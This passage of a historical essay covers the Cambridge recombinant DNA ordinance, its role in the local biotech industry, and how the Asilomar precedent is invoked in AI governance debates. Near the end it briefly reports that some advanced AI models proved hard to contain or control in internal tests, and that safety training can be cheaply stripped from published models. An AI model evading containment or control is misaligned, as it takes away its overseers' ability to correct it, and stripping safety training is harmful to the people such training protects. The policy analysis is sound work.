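On 7 February 1977 the council wrote these conditions into the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). The ordinance created the Cambridge Biohazards Committee to review every proposal and visit laboratories. It prohibited experiments that needed more than P3 and EK2 containment. If NIH lowered the containment grade for an experiment, the committee still had to approve the change. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

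The board had also asked the federal government to extend the Guidelines to industry, run the registry and pay for health monitoring. The city's own ordinance covered every recombinant DNA experiment in Cambridge, including privately funded ones.

The city council passed the ordinance 9–0. Vellucci had first tried to ban the research outright, and when that failed he voted for the ordinance but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to Dalton in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Park and Thacher say that a permanent ban on P3 and P4 work lost by only 6–5, but that count is impossible because the council had nine members.

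### Krimsky's verdict and the objections

Krimsky thought the board had disproved the idea that ordinary citizens cannot understand a complicated technical dispute and reach a sensible decision. He called its report "a statement against elitism and self-regulation". He was judging as a participant, since he had helped write the report, and this is the sort of claim Leber has in mind when he complains of a Cambridge legend. The report does support Krimsky's description of it, since the board wrote that decisions about hazardous research "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment".

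Councillor Saundra Graham objected at the hearings that residents lacked the expertise, and asked why scientists had left the problem to the council. But The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, prominent Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the debate, were both impressed by the board's work. The board also knew more than its critics had feared. Brusch knew about infectious disease, a weak point at Asilomar, though a panel drawn at random might have had nobody like him.

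Lay people may believe whoever argues best, but the board does not seem to have done so. Cambridge Day says the supporters of the research had the more polished case, as well as the existing data. Harvard and MIT scientists also set up counters in the street and took council representatives around their laboratories, and Science for the People complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers for both sides at the council's hearings. Harvard and NIH scientists told the board that the Guidelines were more than adequate, but the board did not accept them as they stood.

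Park and Thacher credit the board's independence partly to the dissenting scientists and technicians who testified. This makes the method harder to copy elsewhere, because Cambridge had an unusual number of biologists willing to contradict their colleagues in public. King says some of his colleagues walked past him without a greeting for years afterwards. A board in a town with one laboratory and no dissenters would hear a much less balanced case.

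One complaint is that a city can only move research somewhere else. Even Ackermann, who steered the ordinance through, said that scientists who couldn't work in their laboratories would "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. Tom Maniatis left Harvard to work at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, took some of his gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared delay at home. David Baltimore told MIT's provost that Cambridge was forbidding work that NIH allowed, and wrote "We need to be cloning now."

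Moving an experiment can still make it safer. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* notes that Maniatis went to Cold Spring Harbor for tighter security, which Harvard could not yet offer. Moving the work out of a crowded city helps if the danger is that a leak will sicken the neighbours, but it makes little difference if the danger is a worldwide epidemic. The chair of Harvard's biohazards committee had accidentally made this point before the hearings, when he said that after an escape "we might as well be talking about the world". A city ordinance is nearly useless against that kind of hazard unless other places adopt similar rules. Eight other cities and two states did pass laws, according to Cambridge Day.

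The Harvard laboratory that had prompted the dispute never opened for recombinant DNA work. By the time it was ready, NIH had relaxed its rules, and the university turned the space into offices.

Science for the People was instead disappointed that the board, like the scientists at Asilomar, had considered only safety. Park and Thacher wanted someone to ask who would profit from genetic engineering, who would bear the risk, and what alternatives society was ignoring. They conceded that it would have been bizarre for the board to take on those questions by itself. The board's members agreed that the questions mattered and called for a wider public discussion, but said they lay outside their task.

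The narrow task was practical because the city's authority came from its power to protect public health. The council would have had a much weaker legal case if it had stopped research because it disliked where genetics was heading. King thought it was "a big enough struggle just to keep people from getting sick".

### Whether the rules built an industry

Cambridge is now one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and 130 companies hold permits for biological research there. The city's ordinance was the most restrictive in the country, but Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that it unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment that helped anchor the industry there. A company about to spend millions on a building may prefer strict rules it knows to lenient ones that could change after the next public meeting.

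Scheffler found Biogen's internal papers from 1980, when the company was choosing a site for an American laboratory. Its American scientific advisers said that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance for the performance of the lab", which in practice meant Cambridge. Its finance chief admitted that the city's rules were stricter than elsewhere, but noted that the battle there "has been fought", while neighbouring communities were uncertain. He had also failed to find a suitable site in Somerville, next door. The universities drew Biogen to the area, and the settled rules were a reason to accept Cambridge.

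Cambridge accidentally repealed its 1977 rules in 1978, and by 1980 its Biohazards Committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. Biogen's letter of inquiry brought the repeal to light, and the company then helped work out a replacement that covered large-scale production. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted a yearly review of its permit, which might have shut a finished plant. The council passed the new ordinance 8–1 in April 1981, with only Vellucci against, and The Harvard Crimson reported that firms would have to share the cost of enforcement. Biogen therefore built under terms it had helped negotiate, and the 1977 ordinance deserves credit mainly for giving both sides a starting point.

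The Genetics Institute, a company Ptashne founded, wanted to be within fifteen minutes of Harvard by public transport. In late 1980 it chose a building in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules because it had no university laboratories doing the work. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan, and one alderman asked how people in Somerville were supposed to feel if the scientists themselves had been frightened five years earlier. The city would not issue a permit, and the company gave up on Somerville. It then tried Boston, which had no rules either, and hundreds of residents came to hearings while the city wrote some. The company opened there but moved to Cambridge in 1982.

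All three sites were close to Harvard, so proximity to the university cannot explain why Cambridge was easier. This case is the best evidence that settled rules had their own effect, but it involves only one company, and the Boston site also lacked room for manufacturing.

California is evidence against any stronger claim. Genentech chose South San Francisco partly because it feared public demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus, another early firm, put its recombinant DNA laboratories outside Berkeley for similar reasons. The industry flourished in California too, so strict local rules were clearly not necessary for a biotechnology centre. Both regions did have leading research universities, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), an article about Scheffler's research, also cites local talent as a reason firms came.

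Money also mattered. In 1980 Massachusetts voters limited property taxes, which gave cities a strong incentive to attract businesses. The Genetics Institute's chief executive recalled that before a vote on the company's new site, Vellucci told him privately, "I'm going to roast you", but added that he wanted the company there. At the opening of a Biogen plant, the mayor said he had no fear of recombinant DNA "as long as it paid taxes". Clem, who had asked Ptashne what he would do with a dangerous organism, became the largest developer of biotechnology research property east of the Mississippi, according to The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023).

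The rules probably helped the industry more later, when companies needed loans. Laboratories could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and were hard to convert to other uses, so banks and landlords asked the Biohazards Committee for proof that a firm had its approvals. The Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, a trade group, began encouraging other towns to copy Cambridge, which it would probably not have done if the rules hurt its members. By 2024 about ninety communities around Boston had rules of their own. The group's model ordinance gave decisions to local health boards instead of public hearings, so the industry liked settled rules partly because they helped it avoid more hearings like those of 1976.

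Cambridge still has its own recombinant DNA ordinance. Under the 1993 text in the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), if NIH abolishes its guidelines, the last ones in effect will still apply in the city.

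## How the episode is used in arguments about AI

In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published Grace's case study of Asilomar. The study relies heavily on Krimsky's book and is the clearest direct use of it in writing about AI. Preparing for dangers from AI seemed unusually ambitious, and Grace wanted to know whether people had ever managed something similar, rather than to find rules to copy.

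### Six tests from 2015

Grace asked Alexander Berger of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, what made work on AI safety look unpromising. Grace then checked the recombinant DNA episode for six discouraging features.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI risk in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty: the danger is unlike earlier ones | Yes, though mutants and introduced species offered some precedent | Yes, more so |
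| Low scientific concern: few eminent scientists are worried | No, eminent biologists led the effort | Largely yes, AI researchers rarely led |
| Complex prediction: the danger is hard to reason about | Yes | Yes, about equally |
| Specific solution: the precautions have little use if the danger is unreal | Mostly, apart from better laboratory safety | Mixed |
| Little feedback: people can't safely learn from mistakes | Yes | Yes |
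| Early action: work begins fifteen years or more ahead | No, the experiments were already possible | Mostly yes |

On scientific concern, Grace quotes Krimsky's remark that the list of signatories to the Berg letter "reads like a Who's Who in molecular biology" (p. 84). Three of the five organisers of the 1975 conference won Nobel Prizes. On early action, Baltimore told Grace that participants spent little time on dangers more than five years away because they were busy with what was already possible.

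In Grace's comparison, the recombinant DNA episode closely matched AI on most features. The match was meant to help in judging the odds for AI, since people working on it had less reason to despair if biologists had succeeded against similar difficulties. But it is hard to say that the biologists succeeded, because the organisms seem to have been harmless. The comparison is better evidence that eminent scientists will act on a speculative danger than that their action would have worked if the danger had been real.

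Both differences have shrunk since 2015. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an academic recalls a 2017 AI meeting at Asilomar where the academics disliked speculation because earlier researchers had overpromised and given the field a bad name. In October 2026 the same academic went to an event run by FAR.AI, a safety nonprofit, where the main topic was arguably AI that builds better AI. These are one person's impressions, but there is also survey evidence of concern. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything.

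The danger also now looks less than fifteen years away. Scher and colleagues cite experts whose median estimates for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely.

By October 2026 some leaders of the AI race were calling for a slowdown. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, asked on American public radio whether they could follow the biologists' example. Fountain described the obstacle as a collective action problem, because nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does.

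The biologists of 1974 had a milder version of this problem. Anyone who broke the moratorium could have got ahead of those who kept it, but academic scientists have to publish a result to get credit for it, so the violation would eventually have become public. A company, however, can profit from a model that outsiders never see. Axios also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. A pause in AI would therefore need some form of inspection, which the biologists managed without.

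### Asilomar again, in 2017 and 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that technology entrepreneurs and academics started in 2014, modelled a conference on the recombinant DNA meeting and held it at the same place. In January 2017 it invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs, lawyers, economists and philosophers to the Asilomar conference grounds for two and a half days. They produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and long-term issues, which thousands of people and organisations have signed.

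Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, complain that many of the 2017 principles are vague. They have a point, especially in comparison with the 1975 statement, which sorted experiments by danger and matched them to levels of containment, so a biologist could look up what a particular experiment required. Under the 2017 principles, researchers and policymakers should have "constructive and healthy exchanges", and people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". A researcher could not tell from either principle whether to run a particular experiment.

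In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, so that they and outside experts could develop safety protocols. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. The companies kept training. Eminent support, one of the things that set recombinant DNA apart in Grace's study, was not enough to stop them. The Berg letter succeeded with far fewer signatures because several of its signers were doing the experiments themselves.

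Blue and Hogan argue that the institute repeated the faults of 1975. They accuse it of promoting longtermism, which they describe as a movement to protect people in the distant future from catastrophe, and of drawing attention away from present harms such as surveillance and discrimination. This accusation is nearly the reverse of Krimsky's complaint that the 1975 agenda was too narrow. Blue and Hogan acknowledge the contrast, but they overstate the biologists' knowledge a little when they say that the experts understood the earlier risks. The plasmid group at Asilomar admitted that it knew too little about epidemics. The charge against the institute is also weaker now, because some of the people who fear a catastrophe are worried about models that already exist.

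Blue and Hogan make a stronger case about the public. Outsiders could read the 2017 proceedings afterwards but did not help set the agenda, and several leading critics of existing AI systems, among them Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, did not attend. Science for the People was similarly absent in 1975. Blue and Hogan also object to the 2023 letter's closing hope of giving society "a chance to adapt", because it treats the public as people who must adjust to AI rather than people who might shape it.

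Blue and Hogan's last charge is that the process strengthened industry's control. They quote Paul Berg, who wrote in 2008 that publicly funded scientists should find common cause with the public early, because once corporate scientists dominate the research "it will simply be too late". Berg was writing about Asilomar and biology. His sentence refers to early-stage technologies in general, but Blue and Hogan, not Berg, applied it to AI.

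Berg's own account complicates the warning, because he says companies followed the NIH Guidelines more carefully than universities did. But academics had written those rules before most of the companies existed, and companies can more easily follow a rule that already binds their rivals than agree on one with them. The charge also fits the 2017 principles better than the 2023 letter, which asked companies to stop work they expected to profit from. Blue and Hogan answer that the letter still left the laboratories in charge of the rules.

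Biologists also had doubts about repeating Asilomar. Many of the original organisers met with philosophers, lawyers and officials 25 years later. The participants agreed that the old model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised and commercial ties had given scientists too many conflicts of interest. Berg nevertheless helped to organise a similar meeting in 2015 on editing the genes of human embryos, which the scientist He Jiankui went on to do in 2018.

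### Asilomar as proof that restraint works

Other writers treat the biologists' pause as a success. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses it to answer the argument that strict rules would keep safety researchers away from the advanced systems they need to study. In Abiri's account, the biologists paused, assessed the risks and wrote graded containment rules "that enabled decades of transformative research without a single documented public health incident".

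The order of events is right. The claim about incidents, for which Abiri relies on Berg's 2008 essay, is also right as far as anyone knows. The word "enabled" is harder to defend, because much of that research took place after NIH had relaxed the rules. Abiri needs only the narrower point that research can continue under strict rules, which the record supports.

The delay is more of a problem. Walters's upper estimate for biology is two or three years, which is a long time for a company with rivals a few months behind. Abiri would answer that such leads aren't worth protecting, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

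Scher and colleagues at MIRI, which published Grace's study, ask for much more. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China that might last for decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, as well as research that advances towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. They cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept prohibitions on research.

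Biologists did accept some limits on their research, but their moratorium covered only selected experiments and lasted seven months. A decades-long ban on a field's central work would be a very different request. Grace was cautious about the comparison, writing that a complete halt would be "a vast sacrifice" and that the biologists' smaller bans were probably not very informative about it. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues doesn't depend on goodwill, though. It would have inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and a register of AI chips, so it could work even if the precedent doesn't apply.

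*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) cites Asilomar as a sign that people may restrict the spread of findings when the public health hazard is severe. This is a misreading, because the biologists restricted experiments and publicised their worries. The physicist Leo Szilard is a better example. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he persuaded some journals in 1939 to hold back papers on nuclear fission. Soviet physicists noticed that fewer papers were appearing and concluded that nuclear weapons must be a serious possibility. Rivals would probably notice an unannounced pause in AI too.

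### A residents' board for AI

Luis Campos, a historian of science, revisited the Cambridge hearings on their fiftieth anniversary in "Recombining Representation", a 2026 essay in *Science*. In Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, Campos says that the technologies differ but that "the ways that we make sense of new technologies" are often familiar. His claim is about how people argue, and it does not commit him to any particular institution for AI.

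Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, organised a symposium there on the hearings in June 2026 with Campos and the historian Robin Scheffler. The museum also helped to stage a play about the hearings. Gorman then argued in an opinion article in the *Observer*, quoted by MIT News, that people wrongly see the choice as "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition", when Cambridge had proved "there is a third path".

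The extracts in MIT STS Program's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026) go beyond the historical record in places. Gorman writes that the residents "were trusted to weigh an existential risk", but the city manager had asked them about public health within the city. Gorman also credits them with safety and "the most innovative square mile on the planet", but the organisms were probably safe anyway, and biotechnology companies came largely for the universities. The stronger part of the case is that lay people questioned experts for months and reached a decision that scientists on both sides respected.

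Gorman concedes that recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", whereas AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. This is a large concession. The Cambridge board could give a useful answer in 1976 because Harvard wanted to build a particular laboratory and the city had the power to stop it. If a board in Cambridge turned down a chatbot today, residents could still use it over the internet. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) similarly argues that it is too late for a debate before deployment, and that strict rules now would mostly shut down good uses while malicious ones continued.

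A local board could still decide how the city's own schools and police use AI, but a rule that works well for one kind of use can do nothing about the others. American courts limited the polygraph, or lie detector, in this way, as Issues in Science and Technology recounts. A judge refused to admit polygraph evidence at a murder trial in 1922, which led to a rule that scientific evidence must come from generally accepted methods. The polygraph stayed at the margins of criminal justice, but by 1983 employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year to screen people for jobs.

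AI training is easier to locate than AI use. Scher and colleagues note that advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the building that houses them is AI's closest equivalent to Harvard's planned laboratory. A board with authority over that building would have a definite question to answer. But the harm might fall anywhere, so it is hard to see why the neighbours should decide for everyone else. A national board would have a better claim, though its members would lack the local knowledge and easy access to laboratories that helped in Cambridge. It would also need insiders willing to contradict their employers, and the Axios report suggests that some exist.

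In 2025, Cambridge held a town hall meeting about a future with AI, according to Cambridge Day. A general discussion like that gives residents nothing to approve or refuse. An essay in Issues in Science and Technology more usefully suggests that specialists and lay people should review a technology repeatedly as it and its uses change. The essay wrongly says that Asilomar recommended extending the moratorium, which the conference ended, but the advice doesn't depend on that.

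### Comparing the two cases

Grace reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspects agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small and competition was weaker. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, which should make agreement easier, whereas Berg recalled that splicing DNA soon became simple enough for a high-school experiment. But these companies are commercial rivals in rival countries, which makes agreement harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

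Companies also became involved at a different stage. Grace thought that their small role at first may have made it easier to restrict recombinant DNA, and that their later involvement probably helped to prevent further regulation. AI was a large business before anyone had agreed on comparable rules.

Nobody in AI has the power over researchers that NIH had as their main funder. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a system in which AI laboratories define safety, test themselves and interpret the results. It also says that no institution can compel a laboratory to withdraw a model. But two months later, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026).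 A government evidently can act as an enforcer, but an order against one company gives the others much less guidance than the NIH rules gave biologists, who could read them before planning an experiment.

New York's RAISE Act is closer to a standing rule. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), from January 2027 it will require AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company above that threshold. Cambridge's fines were also small, but the city could close a laboratory. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* finds stronger leverage in computing power. Autonomous AI researchers would need a great deal of it, so its suppliers could set conditions, much as NIH did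 with grants.

Containment is harder to apply to AI. A company can achieve something like physical containment by keeping a model on its own computers and letting people use it only through a monitored connection. But a model is a file, and Abiri points out that someone who steals a single copy can run or retrain it elsewhere. Safety training looks a little like weakening the *E. coli*, since it is meant to keep the model harmless wherever it goes. Abiri cites research showing that people can cheaply remove that training from a published model, which resembles George Church's discovery that the disabled bacteria could survive after all.

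Berg's laboratory stopped before it put the SV40 hybrid into a living cell. Anthropic and OpenAI have already built the models that worry their staff, and Axios reported that some have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A pause now could delay the release of these models and the training of their successors, but it would come later in the process than the 1974 pause did.

Relaxing the rules as evidence arrived suited the biologists partly because the organism stayed much the same, so what they learned about the laboratory strain of *E. coli* in 1977 was still useful a few years later. Evidence that one AI model is safe is a weaker guide to the safety of a more capable successor. Scher and colleagues note that better methods let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed limit on training would loosen in effect, permitting more powerful systems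 each year. Regulators would have to keep tightening the limit to hold the risk steady, and researchers are likely to resist that more than the biologists resisted the relaxation of their rules.
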